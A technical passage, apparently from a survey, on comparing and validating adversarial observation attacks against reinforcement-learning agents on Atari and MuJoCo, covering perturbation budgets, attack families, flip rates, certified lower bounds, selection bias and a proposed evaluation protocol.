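The number of standard deviations that an Atari budget of 1/255 represents depends on how much the pixel varies. Suppose a pixel in Pong has a brightness of 0.2, except in the 1 per cent of frames where the ball covers it and raises it to 0.8. Its standard deviation is about 0.06, so 1/255 is about 0.07 standard deviations, similar to a MuJoCo budget. If the ball covers the pixel in 10 per cent of frames, 1/255 is only about 0.02 standard deviations. A background pixel that never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so the conversion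 is undefined. A MuJoCo budget can't be converted to the Atari scale either, because a joint's velocity has no fixed range like a pixel's range from black to white.

Even when the unit is the same, researchers choose budgets to suit the task and the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, with budgets of 0.05 on Walker2d and 1.5 on Reacher, where a robot arm must touch a target. On the Atari game Seaquest, Sun and colleagues used a budget ten times as large for an agent trained with A2C as for one trained with DQN.

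The budget alone can't predict how much an attack lowers the return. A changed observation first changes the agent's policy, by an amount that depends on the agent's network. The changed policy then lowers the return, by an amount that depends on the environment. Either amount can differ between two tasks with the same budget.

### The number of components

The budget limits each component separately, so the overall size of the change grows with the number of components. If the attacker moves all $d$ components by $\epsilon$, the overall length of the change is

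$$\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt d .$$

With a budget of 1/255 per component, an attack on an Atari observation with 28,224 components can make a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 0.66. The maximum length is 0.21 for a budget of 0.05 on Walker2d's 17 readings, and 1.58 for a budget of 0.15 on Ant's 111 readings. The Atari budget is therefore about 13 times smaller than Walker2d's per component, but allows a perturbation about three times as long overall.

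Neither measure correctly ranks attacks by strength. If an action's score were a weighted sum of the observation's components, with weights $w_i$, the attacker could change the score by at most $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The weights differ between trained networks, so the same $\epsilon$ can have very different effects on two agents with observations of the same size.

More components give an attacker more ways to do harm, but they also make SA-RL much harder to train. Sun and colleagues trained it against 13 Atari agents, and for each agent, the return under SA-RL differed from the return under random noise by no more than 9 per cent of the clean return. On Walker2d, SA-RL reduced an ordinary agent's return from 4,472 to 1,086. An evaluator who used only SA-RL would conclude that the Atari agents were almost immune and the Walker2d agent was fragile, although PA-AD made several of the same Atari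 agents fail completely.

### Stacked frames and control from pixels

An Atari agent that observes the last four frames sees each frame at four consecutive steps. If the threat model lets the attacker perturb the whole observation, the attacker can give the same frame a different perturbation at each of those steps. An attacker who tampers with the camera can alter each frame only once, and the change stays in the observation for the next three steps.

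An attacker who controls the whole frame stack can carry out every attack that is possible through the camera, as well as some that are not. The agent's worst-case return is therefore at least as high under camera attacks as under stack attacks, and two papers that both report a budget of 1/255 could describe attackers of different strength. The camera attacker also has to plan further ahead, because each perturbation becomes part of later observations.

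World-model agents such as DreamerV3 also complicate the comparison. In the threat model of Guo and colleagues, the agent builds its internal state from the whole history of altered images and past actions, so one perturbation can affect decisions long after the attacker makes it. An ordinary MuJoCo agent without memory chooses each action from the current observation vector alone. An attacker can make a joint's velocity reading disagree with the change in its position, and the agent can't detect the mismatch because it has no record of earlier positions.

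The WMAttack experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, where agents work from pixels, share features with both domains. They alter only camera images, so the budget is in brightness levels, as on Atari, but the agent outputs continuous forces, as in MuJoCo. The attacker can change the agent's perception of a joint angle only through the part of the network that interprets the image, and that part differs between agents. A budget of 10/255 on an image of a hopping robot therefore has no fixed equivalent in joint readings, and the WMAttack results do not show how vulnerable an agent is when it receives those readings directly.

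### Episodes that end in a fall

The rules for ending an episode can make equally successful attacks look different. In MuJoCo's Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, so an agent that is made to fall once loses all the reward it could still have collected. Control Suite episodes usually run for 1,000 steps regardless of what the agent does, so the agent may recover.

Suppose an agent earns one point for each step that its robot stays upright, in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, and an attack knocks the robot over about once in every 100 upright steps. If the episode ends with the first fall, the return is about 100. If the episode continues and the robot takes 50 steps to get up, it is upright for two-thirds of the time and the return is about 667. The attack is equally good at knocking the robot over in both cases, but the agent loses 90 per cent of its return in the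 first and 33 per cent in the second.

Real benchmarks contain such pairs of tasks. Zhang and colleagues attacked a MuJoCo agent that balances a pole on a cart. The agent earns a point per step until the pole tips over, and the attack cut its return from 1,000 to 92. WMAttack removed about half of the return on a similar balancing task in the Control Suite, where the episode continues after the pole tips. The agents, inputs and budgets differ, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the ending rule, but that rule alone could produce a gap of this size.

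Ending an episode early can also protect the agent from further losses. HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the agent falls, so an attacked agent can keep running backwards and collecting negative rewards, as the ordinary agent did under SA-RL.

### WMAttack's budgets

Guo and colleagues attacked both Atari and control agents from pixels, so their results come closest to a direct comparison. But WMAttack sets the budget as part of its search, and the resulting budgets differed between the two suites.

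| Selected budget | Atari games | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 7 | 0 |
| 10/255 | 5 | 20 |
| 20/255 | 8 | 0 |
| 22/255 | 5 | 0 |
| 26/255 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 26 Atari attacks, 14 used at least twice the budget of every continuous-control attack. Six exceeded the stated search range of 2/255 to 20/255. Guo and colleagues note that they may adjust the exact values for different hardware or evaluation budgets, which might explain the values above the range.

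The attacker's changes may differ in size from the listed budgets. In 23 of the Atari configurations and seven of the continuous-control ones, the allocation rule adjusts the budget at each decision according to the agent's confidence. A reader would need to know the largest change made to any frame to tell which threat model the attack satisfies.

The utility score also does not penalise larger perturbations. Any attack possible at 8/255 is also possible at 20/255, so an ideal search could always choose the largest available budget without reducing the damage. WMAttack nevertheless selected 8/255 or 10/255 in 12 games and 10/255 in every control task. Either it did not try larger budgets in those games and tasks, or its attacks used them badly.

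Some comparisons between different budgets are still possible. If the listed budgets are true maximums, damage at 8/255 is a lower bound on the worst-case damage at 10/255. On the Atari game Assault, DreamerV3's normalised reward fell by 0.519 at 8/255, while DreamerV2's fell by 0.253 at 10/255. DreamerV3 did worse under the smaller budget, but a better attack on DreamerV2 could reverse the order. On Alien, DreamerV3's drop was 0.671 at 20/255 and DreamerV2's was 0.312 at 10/255. The larger budget could explain some or all of that gap.

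The comparison between Atari and control could easily change with the Atari budget. The median drop is 0.84 in the 14 Atari games with budgets of 20/255 or more, and 0.77 in the 12 games with budgets of 10/255 or less. The control median, at a budget of 10/255, falls between them at 0.81. This split is not a fair test of the budget's effect, because the two groups contain different games and the search set each game's budget.

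A matched comparison would fix the same few budgets in advance, such as 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and run a separate search at each one on every task. It would enforce the limit on every frame and give the competing searches the same limits. Guo and colleagues report neither such a comparison nor the budgets that random search and the Claudini-style search selected.

Without knowing those budgets, we can't rule out that WMAttack beat random search on Atari because it used larger perturbations. On continuous control, this explanation is unlikely unless random search happened to select much smaller perturbations, because WMAttack always chose 10/255, which is near the middle of the stated range.

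### The strongest attack changes with the suite

The WMAttack results suggest that running one attack at one budget on every task would favour one suite. The table counts the tasks on which each attack family was best, first by utility, which is how Guo and colleagues rank the attacks, and then by reward drop alone. The reward-drop counts and the medians come from their per-task figures. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, and APGD-DLR uses a loss based on differences between action scores.

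| Family | Best by utility: Atari | Control | Best by drop: Atari | Control | Median drop: Atari | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 17 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| APGD-DLR | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| FAB | 2 | 14 | 1 | 11 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| PhysCond-WMA | 4 | 2 | 15 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Square Attack | – | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0.03 |

The counts by drop omit two ties in each suite.

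Which domain appears more robust would depend on the choice of attack. With APGD-CE alone, the median Atari agent would appear to lose twice as much of its return as the median control agent. FAB alone would reverse the result, with a median drop of 0.20 on Atari and 0.70 on control.

PhysCond-WMA did similar damage in both suites and was the strongest Atari attack by drop. It ranked first by utility in only four Atari games because utility also penalizes running time. PhysCond-WMA would be the best single attack for evaluating these agents, but it would still miss much of the damage on some tasks. On the easy version of the control task in which a robotic finger turns an object, its drop was 0.339, compared with 0.553 for FAB.

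Attacks with the same name can differ between Atari and continuous control. Cross-entropy needs a discrete set of actions, and FAB needs a boundary between them. A policy that outputs continuous forces has neither, so both attacks need a different loss on control tasks. Part of FAB's weakness on Atari may also come from the search over configurations. After eight configurations, the best utility for FAB on Atari averaged −0.070 with WMAttack and 0.069 with random search.

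The same problem affects evaluations of agents without world models. Robust Sarsa works only with continuous actions, and Huang and colleagues' best-action attack works only with discrete ones. For ordinary agents, Sun and colleagues report both Atari and MuJoCo results for only four attacks: random noise, MAD, SA-RL and PA-AD.

### Why action flip rates do not compare

The action flip rate is another possible measure of an attack's strength, but Guo and colleagues define it in two ways. On Atari, a decision counts as flipped if the agent's top action changes. For continuous control, it counts as flipped if the total shift across all components of the action exceeds a small threshold $\kappa$:

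$$\sum_j |u_j-\tilde u_j|>\kappa .$$

Here $u_j$ is one component of the clean action and $\tilde u_j$ is the same component under attack. Guo and colleagues do not state the value of $\kappa$. A lower threshold would raise the flip rate even if the agent's behaviour did not change.

| Task | Flip rate | Reward drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pong (Atari) | 32% | 1.971 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 48% | 0.879 |
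| Acrobot swing-up (control) | 33% | 0.986 |
| Walker stand (control) | 92% | 0.149 |
| Reacher easy (control) | 94% | 0.139 |

In the Pong result, the attack changed a third of the agent's decisions, and the agent apparently lost every point. In the walker task, it changed nearly all the decisions, but the agent kept about 85 per cent of its return. A standing robot can tolerate many small shifts in its joint forces, but a Pong player loses the point if it moves the wrong way as the ball arrives.

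The control definition also tends to give higher flip rates for robots with many joints, because it adds up the shifts across joints. If each joint's force changes by 0.01, the total shift is 0.01 for a robot with one motor and 0.12 for one with twelve. The results fit this pattern, with an average flip rate of 60 per cent on the six control tasks with a single motor and 96 per cent on the six with at least six motors. The average drop was nevertheless smaller in the second group, at 0.62 compared with 0.70. The tasks differ in other ways, so the number of motors may not fully explain these results.

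Atari flip rates can also misrepresent attack strength. A random action differs from the agent's top action 67 per cent of the time in a game with three actions and 94 per cent of the time in a game with 18. Some flips are harmless because both actions have the same effect. In Pong, for example, the paddle moves the same way whether or not the player holds down the fire button.

These differences affect WMAttack's search because the utility includes the flip rate. On the walker task, flips contributed 0.230 to the utility, more than the drop did.

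The total variation distance used in Zhang and colleagues' bound is a more principled measure. It compares the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack. But for a DQN agent, the distance is 1 if the top action changes and 0 otherwise, so its average over decisions is the flip rate. For an agent with Gaussian actions, the distance also depends on the policy's standard deviation. A shift of 0.1 in a one-dimensional action gives a distance of 0.38 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.04 if it is 1. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, any shift gives a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues add artificial noise to such policies to make the distance useful, so the result depends on how much noise they add.

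### Equal budgets and curves over the budget

Using the same perturbation budget allows a fair comparison of agents on the same task, provided they receive the same input, their observations are normalised in the same way and the attacker may alter the same parts of the history. A budget applied to both Atari frames and robot sensor readings has the same numerical value but doesn't represent a comparable change. If the continuous-control agent also receives pixels, the budget allows the same change in brightness, but that change doesn't necessarily have the same effect on the task.

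Even on one task, a test at a single attack size can favour the agent that trained at that size. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained HalfCheetah agents further under attacks of a constant size. Each agent became robust to attacks of about that size, but the protection carried over poorly to much smaller or larger ones.

A curve of return against budget avoids this problem by showing the agent's performance over a range of budgets. The evaluator can also read off the budget at which the agent loses half its return. Budgets on Atari and MuJoCo still have different units, but the ratio of two agents' budgets on the same task has no units.

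For example, suppose an ordinary Pong agent loses half of its possible points at a budget of 0.1/255 and a defended one at 1/255. On Hopper, the ordinary agent loses half of its return at 0.02 and the defended one at 0.06. The defence increases the tolerated budget tenfold on Pong and threefold on Hopper. An evaluator can compare these ratios without converting brightness into standard deviations. The ratios measure how much the defence helps on each task, not whether the Pong agent is more robust than the Hopper agent.

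A stronger attack can only lower the budget at which an agent loses half of its return. The ratio of a defended agent's budget to an ordinary agent's therefore depends on the attacks too. If an evaluator attacks the ordinary agent well and the defended one badly, the ratio will exaggerate the benefit of the defence.

### Equal search effort

An evaluator could instead give every task the same amount of search and compare the damage. This would show what an attacker with limited time could achieve, but the amount of search can be measured in several ways, including time and the number of configurations tried. On Atari, WMAttack's evaluations took nearly eight times as long on IRIS as on DreamerV3, so with equal time the search could try far fewer configurations on IRIS.

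Equal effort also doesn't bring every search equally close to the strongest attack. For the two APGD versions and PhysCond-WMA, going from four to eight configurations raised WMAttack's average best utility by about 0.09 on Atari and 0.04 on control. The Atari searches were still improving faster when they stopped, so they may have been further from the strongest attack. These figures measure utility, so they are only weak evidence about the return. SA-RL on Atari is a clearer case, since it failed despite having as many training steps as PA-AD.

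### Equal effect on the return

The remaining option is to define strength by an attack's effect on the return. Schott and colleagues do this with reward-preserving attacks, which they developed for training robust agents. They aim to make training difficult without making the task impossible. In their example, an agent in open country can cope with badly distorted observations, but the same distortion on a narrow bridge might make it impossible to cross. An attack of constant size is therefore too weak in some places and too strong in others.

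The method sets a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the clean and worst-case returns that must remain achievable from every state and action. Let $Q_{\text{clean}}$ be the best expected return without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best under the strongest permitted attack, and $Q_\xi$ the best under attack $\xi$. Each of these assumes a policy that has adapted to the conditions. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if

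$$Q_\xi(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

If the clean value is 3,000, the worst-case value is 600 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least $600+0.6\times2{,}400=2{,}040$ achievable. At $\alpha=1$ the attack cannot reduce the achievable return, and at $\alpha=0$ it can use its full strength.

Nobody can compute these optimal policies for a large task, so Schott and colleagues replace them with a reference policy. An existing gradient attack chooses the direction of the perturbation, and a learned critic chooses its size. The critic estimates the return if the attacker uses a given size now and reward-preserving sizes afterwards. A second network estimates the returns under constant sizes, and its estimates for zero and the maximum size stand in for the clean and worst-case values. The method checks 40 sizes,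 each three-quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that meets the condition. If the critic predicts 1,650 for a size of 0.3, 1,880 for 0.225 and 2,100 for 0.169, the method would pick 0.169 in the example above. During training, it then draws the size at random so that most draws stay within this limit.

Schott and colleagues first tested this on a fixed HalfCheetah agent, which also served as the reference policy. Lower values of $\alpha$ produced larger perturbations on average and lower returns, while values near 1 left the return almost unchanged, so $\alpha$ controlled attack strength in this test. All their experiments use HalfCheetah and limit the overall length of the perturbation, so they don't show whether the method works on Atari or whether $\alpha$ has the same meaning there.

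$\alpha$ is useful as a common scale because it is a share of the return and isn't measured in brightness levels or standard deviations. But calculating it requires an estimate of the worst-case return, which is what a robustness evaluation is meant to find. The estimate comes from one attack at its maximum size, so it may be too high.

The effect of an error is easy to calculate if a fixed agent is its own reference policy. Let $W$ be the agent's true worst-case return, $\hat W$ the evaluator's estimate and $C$ the clean return. An attack that leaves exactly the required return under the estimate preserves a true share of

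$$\alpha_{\text{true}}=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\hat W-W}{C-W}.$$

In the example, suppose the evaluator's attack finds a worst case of 1,800 instead of the true 600. The attack set to $\alpha=0.6$ would then leave the agent with 2,520, which is 80 per cent of the way from the true worst case to the unattacked score. It would do only half the damage that $\alpha=0.6$ is meant to represent. If the attack used for the estimate works well on control but poorly on Atari, the same $\alpha$ will mean a strong attack on control and a weak one on Atari.

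The definition still depends on the original budget, because the worst case depends on how much the attacker may change. The same share of the gap therefore refers to different worst cases at 1/255 on Pong and at 0.075 on Hopper. Schott and colleagues show that the worst case becomes a constant minimum if the attacker can destroy all reward from every state. Using that minimum on every task would remove the dependence on the budget, and $\alpha$ would then measure the share of all obtainable return that remains under attack.

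An evaluator who sets the damage in advance can't also use it as the result. Suppose the attacks on a Pong agent and a Hopper agent both leave 60 per cent of the obtainable return. The results then differ only in the size of the perturbation each attack needed, which is measured in brightness levels for Pong and standard deviations for Hopper.

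## How to check that an attack is strong enough

An evaluator can test an attack on one agent for obvious faults even without being able to compare attack strength across tasks. Carlini and colleagues recommended such tests for image classifiers in 2019, and most of them also apply to agents. The tests usually compare two attacks, one of which should in theory do more damage. If that attack does less damage, the evaluator can conclude, without knowing the worst-case return, that it has a fault.

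### Sanity checks

| Compare the attack with | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | The attack lowers the return | The attack does less harm than leaving the observation alone, which every budget permits |
| Random noise of the same size | A gradient attack lowers the return further | The gradient is zero, hidden or misleading |
| The same attack at a larger budget | The return stays level or falls | The search uses the extra room badly |
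| The same attack at an unlimited budget | The return falls to the floor | The search is broken, or the agent ignores its observations |
| More steps or restarts | The return falls at first, then levels off | If it is still falling, the shorter attack was too weak |
| More configurations | The lowest return levels off | If it is still falling, the search was too small |
| The same attack on an undefended agent | The agent collapses | The attack code probably has a bug |

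A larger budget can't raise the agent's return if the attacker is ideal, but for real attacks on agents, the checks on budget, noise, steps and restarts are only approximate. This is because a higher loss on each observation doesn't guarantee a lower return, which may be why PGD did less damage than FGSM on LunarLander.

An evaluator can tell a poor search from a poor loss by first running the attacks on about 1,000 saved observations. On a fixed observation, more steps or restarts can't lower the loss if the attack keeps the best result it finds, and a larger budget can't lower it if the search also tries the solution from the smaller budget. If the loss falls anyway, the attack has a bug. If the loss rises but the agent's return rises too, the search works but the loss is a poor measure of harm, so the evaluator needs an attack that plans ahead.

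Some of the attacks tested in WMAttack fail even the comparison with no attack. On a Control Suite task in which a four-legged robot runs, Guo and colleagues report normalised drops in score of −0.022 and −0.058 for the two versions of APGD and −0.172 for Square Attack, so the agent scored slightly better under these attacks than with no attack. FAB and PhysCond-WMA caused drops of 0.643 and 0.925, which shows that the agent was very fragile. An evaluator who had only the first three attacks could have seen from the negative drops that something was wrong.

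Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Andam and colleagues ran RS at three budgets on agents trained with SA-Reg, Radial and Advis in three environments. Of the 18 increases in budget, 17 lowered the return, and the other raised it by less than half a point. RS therefore passed the budget check, but it was still too weak on Walker2d at a budget of 0.05, where it left the SA-Reg agent with a return of 803 while SA-RL left it with 401. RS needed a budget of 0.075 to do about as much damage.

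The unlimited budget needs more care with agents than with classifiers because the lowest return an attacker can force is often unknown, even though the attacker can cause any action that the agent takes on some observation. In Pong the lowest return is −21. For a simulated robot, the evaluator can estimate it by training a controller that picks the robot's actions directly and minimises the reward. A quicker reference is the agent's return on blank observations, which an unlimited budget also permits. If a Hopper agent falls over and scores 50 when all its readings are zero, but scores 1,200 under PGD with an unlimited budget, PGD is clearly failing. If the agent instead keeps its full clean return with blank readings, it may be ignoring its observations.

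An evaluator can also easily conclude too early that results have levelled off. With PhysCond-WMA on Atari, WMAttack's best utility averaged 0.796 after one configuration, 0.801 after two, 0.925 after four and 1.015 after eight. An evaluator who stopped after the second configuration because it added only 0.005 would have missed a further gain of 0.214. These figures are for utility, not return, but an evaluator could make the same mistake with returns.

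The formula for random search gives a firmer stopping rule. The evaluator records the lowest return so far, then tries 59 new random configurations. If none produces a lower return, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the configurations in that search space would.

### Bounds from below

To prove that an attack is close to the worst case, the evaluator needs a lower bound on the agent's return that holds for every permitted attack. Passing checks is not enough, however many there are.

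*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Radial training method and two ways to estimate the worst case for agents with discrete actions. Both start from interval bounds. The evaluator passes the whole range of permitted observations through each layer of the network to get a lowest and a highest possible score for every action. An action is possible under attack only if its highest score is at least as large as the largest of the actions' lowest scores.

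Suppose an agent's score is between 4.5 and 5.5 for moving up, between 4.2 and 5.0 for staying still, and between 3.6 and 4.2 for moving down. No permitted attack can make the agent move down, because moving up always scores at least 4.5. An attack might make it stay still.

The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest total reward across all sequences of possible actions. In a deterministic game, this is a lower bound on the return, because these sequences include every episode that an attacker could cause. But the number of sequences grows exponentially. With two possible actions at each step, there are about a million sequences after 20 steps and $10^{30}$ after 100.

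The greedy worst-case reward follows a single branch. At each step, the evaluator makes the agent take the possible action with the lowest score and adds up the rewards, so the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. Oikarinen and colleagues call the result a good estimate of the return under the worst sequence of attacks. It is not a bound, though, and can err in either direction:

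- It can be too high because it doesn't plan. At the two junctions in the earlier example, it turns off and collects 60, while the absolute worst-case reward finds the branch that ends with nothing.
- It can be too low because interval bounds are loose. The ranges for two actions may overlap even though no single observation makes the agent switch, and the greedy method then takes an action that no attacker could cause.

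A greedy value far below the attacked return is still a useful warning that the attack may be too weak. The evaluator can try to turn the greedy calculation into a real attack by searching at each step for an observation that makes the agent take the chosen action.

If interval bounds rule out every action except the agent's original choice at every step, the lower bound on its return under attack equals the clean return. Zhang and colleagues' fully certified agents on Pong and Freeway met this condition. Certifying 98.4 per cent of actions on Bank Heist gives no comparable guarantee, because about 16 in every 1,000 decisions remain uncertified, and changing one of them can take the game into states that nobody has checked.

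Randomised smoothing provides lower bounds for agents that act on noisy observations. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to compute these bounds. The first adds noise throughout the episode and calculates how far an attack could shift the distribution of returns. The second smooths each decision, works out which actions remain possible, and searches the resulting tree, much like the calculation of the absolute worst-case reward.

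*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a bound that covers attackers who adapt their changes as the episode unfolds. Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy agent reaches a chosen return without an attack, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $B$ the overall length of all the attacker's changes in the episode combined. Under attack, the probability of reaching that return is at least

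$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For an agent that succeeds in 95 per cent of noisy episodes with $\sigma=0.2$, the guaranteed success rate is 74 per cent at $B=0.2$, 36 per cent at $B=0.4$ and 9 per cent at $B=0.6$. Changing every pixel of each new 84 by 84 frame by only 1/255 for 1,000 steps gives a $B$ of about 10.4, or 52 times $\sigma$. At that budget the guarantee is practically zero, though the agent may still do well. The certificate applies only to the agent with noise added, so the evaluator must attack the noisy agent.

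### Bracketing the worst case

If $L$ is a certified lower bound and $U$ is the return under the strongest attack found, the worst-case return lies between them:

$$L\;\le\;J^*_\epsilon(\pi)\;\le\;U .$$

Suppose agent A has a certificate of 180 and an attacked return of 520. Its worst case is somewhere between the two, and a better attack or a tighter certificate could narrow that range. If agent B has a certificate of 560 at the same budget, B is more robust than A, because B's worst case is at least 560 and A's is at most 520. If B's certificate is only 300, we can't tell which agent is more robust, even if B's attacked return is 800.

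For Sun, Gao and Weng's smoothed Freeway agent, the worst-case return lies between 28 and the clean return of 34 when the attack stays within the small budget that the certificate covers. At a budget of 0.05 per pixel, the worst-case return lies between zero, the game's minimum, and 6.6.

Brackets are usually wide because both sides are loose. An attack may miss the most damaging sequence of observations, while a certificate has to allow for sequences that may not exist. Interval bounds are especially loose for networks not trained for tight bounds, and the errors build up over an episode. When the bounds allow every action at every step, the absolute worst-case reward is the lowest score that any sequence of actions can produce.

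### Small problems with a known answer

In a small enough problem, the evaluator can compute the strongest attack exactly and see how close the attack code comes to it.

Consider a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2. Reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 100, reaching cell 0 gives a reward of 0, and either ends the episode. The agent moves right with probability 0.95 if it sees cell 1, 0.8 if it sees cell 2 and 0.5 if it sees cell 3. Otherwise it moves left. The attacker can show the agent its true cell or a neighbouring one, but only cells 1 to 3.

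Every cell is worth more than the one to its left, so the best attack always shows the cell that makes a move to the right least likely. This means showing cell 2 when the agent is in cell 1, and cell 3 when it is in cell 2 or 3. The values $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ of the three cells then satisfy

$$V_1=0.8V_2,\qquad V_2=0.5V_3+0.5V_1,\qquad V_3=50+0.5V_2,$$

which gives a return of $V_2=71.4$.

| Attack | Expected return |
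|---|---|
| None | 97.6 |
| Random choice among the permitted cells | 94.0 |
| Largest change in the action probabilities | 80.0 |
| Best | 71.4 |

In cell 3, the attack that maximises the change in action probabilities wrongly shows the agent cell 2. This changes the probability of moving right the most, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. If an evaluator's SA-RL code gets stuck at 80 on this problem, the code or its settings need fixing before anyone uses it on a robot.

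An approximate version of this test works on larger problems. For example, a cart that balances a pole has four readings. Dividing each into 21 levels gives 194,481 states, and allowing five possible changes to each reading gives the attacker 625 choices per state. A computer can work through those 122 million combinations repeatedly until the values settle. The grid makes the computed value inexact, but the evaluator can run the resulting attack in the real simulator. The agent's return under that attack is a valid upper bound on its worst-case return, as long as every change stays within the budget.

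Small problems can expose faulty code and poor planning, but they don't test whether a search can handle the 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation.

### Lucky episodes

When an evaluator tries hundreds of attackers, luck can lower the best result considerably. If 432 attackers are equally strong and their measured averages have normally distributed errors, the lowest average is typically about three standard errors below the true value. With 2,328 attackers, it is about 3.5 standard errors below.

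Suppose an agent's expected return is 1,000 under each of 432 attackers, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 500. With 50 episodes per attacker, the standard error of each average is 71, and the lowest of the 432 averages will be about 790. An evaluator who reports 790 makes the agent look more fragile than it is against these attackers. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, the lowest average will be about 950.

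Running the winning attacker on fresh episodes removes this bias, which comes from luck in the original test episodes. The evaluator should keep the trained attacker unchanged, because an attacker that trained unusually well is still a permitted attack, and its expected return is a valid bound.

Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attacker, which keeps the bias from picking the lowest mean small for most agents, but they don't report re-testing the selected attackers on new episodes. Returns varied widely for some agents. For the SA-Reg agent on Walker2d, the standard deviation of 2,097 implies a standard error of about 66 for a single attacker's mean return. If all 2,328 attackers had been equally strong, the lowest mean would have been about 230 too low. The actual bias is smaller because real attackers differ in strength.

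WMAttack's confirmation stage helps, but choosing the best of ten equally strong candidates by their confirmation scores still overestimates the chosen attack's strength by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The chosen attack therefore needs to be evaluated again on fresh episodes.

### Lucky agents

Selection can also make a defence look too good. Developers usually train many versions of an agent and report one. If they choose the version with the highest return under attack, they tend to choose one on which the attacks happened to fail.

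Suppose ten versions of a defended agent all have a worst-case return of 1,000. The attack search finds strong attacks on nine of them and reduces their returns to 1,100. On the tenth, the search goes badly and the return stays at 2,000. The developers report the tenth because it looks the most robust. Running more episodes with the same attack would only confirm the 2,000, so they need new attacks on the chosen agent.

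Both 2026 studies by Andam and colleagues select agents this way. In the Advis study, they discarded agents with poor clean returns, tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers, and dropped the agents that did poorly. They then ran the full set of attackers on the remaining agents and reported the training configuration that did best. In the companion study, they used 40 RS attackers for the first screening and reported the agent that did best against the full set.

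The lowest returns in both studies may therefore be too high, and the methods did not all get the same number of training configurations. The listed settings give at least 135 for Advis and at most 72 each for SA-Reg and Radial. This difference can't explain the whole ranking, since WocaR-RL appears to have had up to 324 and still did badly.

In the companion study, Andam and colleagues trained RaC-SA and RaC-Radial with three levels of tolerance for lost return. In all six combinations of method and environment, the agent in the main results is the one with the highest return under RS. RS also did much less damage than SA-RL to RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah, which fits this pattern. Choosing agents that resist RS may explain the difference, though a single gap could have other causes.

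Developers can avoid the problem by using one set of attackers to choose the agent, then training a new set and reporting the agent's return under those. They can also choose the agent without using attack results, for example by taking the training run with the median clean return.

### How many episodes

Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the error from using a limited number of episodes. If an evaluator runs $m$ episodes for each of $N$ configurations, then with probability $1-\delta$, every measured utility is within

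$$\zeta_m=\left[\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{|J_c|+1}+w_f\right]\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4N/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true value. Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible episode returns, $J_c$ is the clean return and $w_f=0.25$ is the weight on action flips. The bound leaves out running time and doesn't treat the penalty for variation separately.

The first term in the brackets comes from the return. For Pong, where returns span 42 points, the table shows this term converted back to points, using 432 configurations and 95 per cent confidence. The last column gives the same kind of bound for one attacker on fresh episodes.

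| Episodes per attacker | Error bound, all 432 at once | Error bound, one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.4 | 18.0 |
| 50 | 13.6 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so an evaluator needs 100 times as many episodes to make it ten times smaller. Testing ten times as many configurations would raise the bound that holds for all of them by only about 10 per cent.

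These bounds are conservative because they use only the range of the returns. If single Pong episodes have a standard deviation of 3 points, an ordinary 95 per cent interval from 50 fresh episodes is about ±0.8, compared with ±8.1 from the bound. Both calculations require episodes that differ, but a deterministic agent in a deterministic game repeats the same episode, so the evaluator has to vary the starting conditions.

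### A protocol for one Atari agent and one MuJoCo agent

Take a defended DQN agent that plays Pong and a defended PPO agent that controls Hopper. An evaluator could test them as follows.

1. **Fix the threat model.** In Pong, the attacker may change every pixel in the four-frame stack by up to 1/255. In Hopper, it may change each of the 11 normalised readings by up to 0.075, and the evaluator freezes the normalisation at its values from training. Both attackers have white-box access. If either agent has a filter, every attack must take the filter into account.
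2. **Measure the reference points.** Record the clean return, the return with blank observations and the lowest possible return, if known.
3. **Run the attacks that need no training.** For Pong, these are random noise, FGSM and PGD with the score gap as its loss, with 10 and 50 steps and with one and ten restarts. For Hopper, they are random noise and MAD from a random start. Apply the sanity checks, and run the same code on an undefended agent. Fix any fault before going further.
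4. **Train attackers for each agent.** Use PA-AD for Pong, with PGD to compute the observations, and RS, SA-RL and PA-AD for Hopper. Try 60 random configurations of each.
5. **Apply the stopping rule.** Try another 60 of each. If none lowers the return by a margin set in advance, such as 5 per cent of the distance from the clean return to the floor, stop. Otherwise run another batch. If the Pong agent reaches −21, stop at once.
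6. **Rerun the strongest attacker.** Keep it unchanged and run 1,000 episodes with new random seeds.
7. **Look for a lower bound.** For Pong, compute interval bounds and the share of certified decisions. For Hopper, state that there is no certificate unless the agent uses smoothing.

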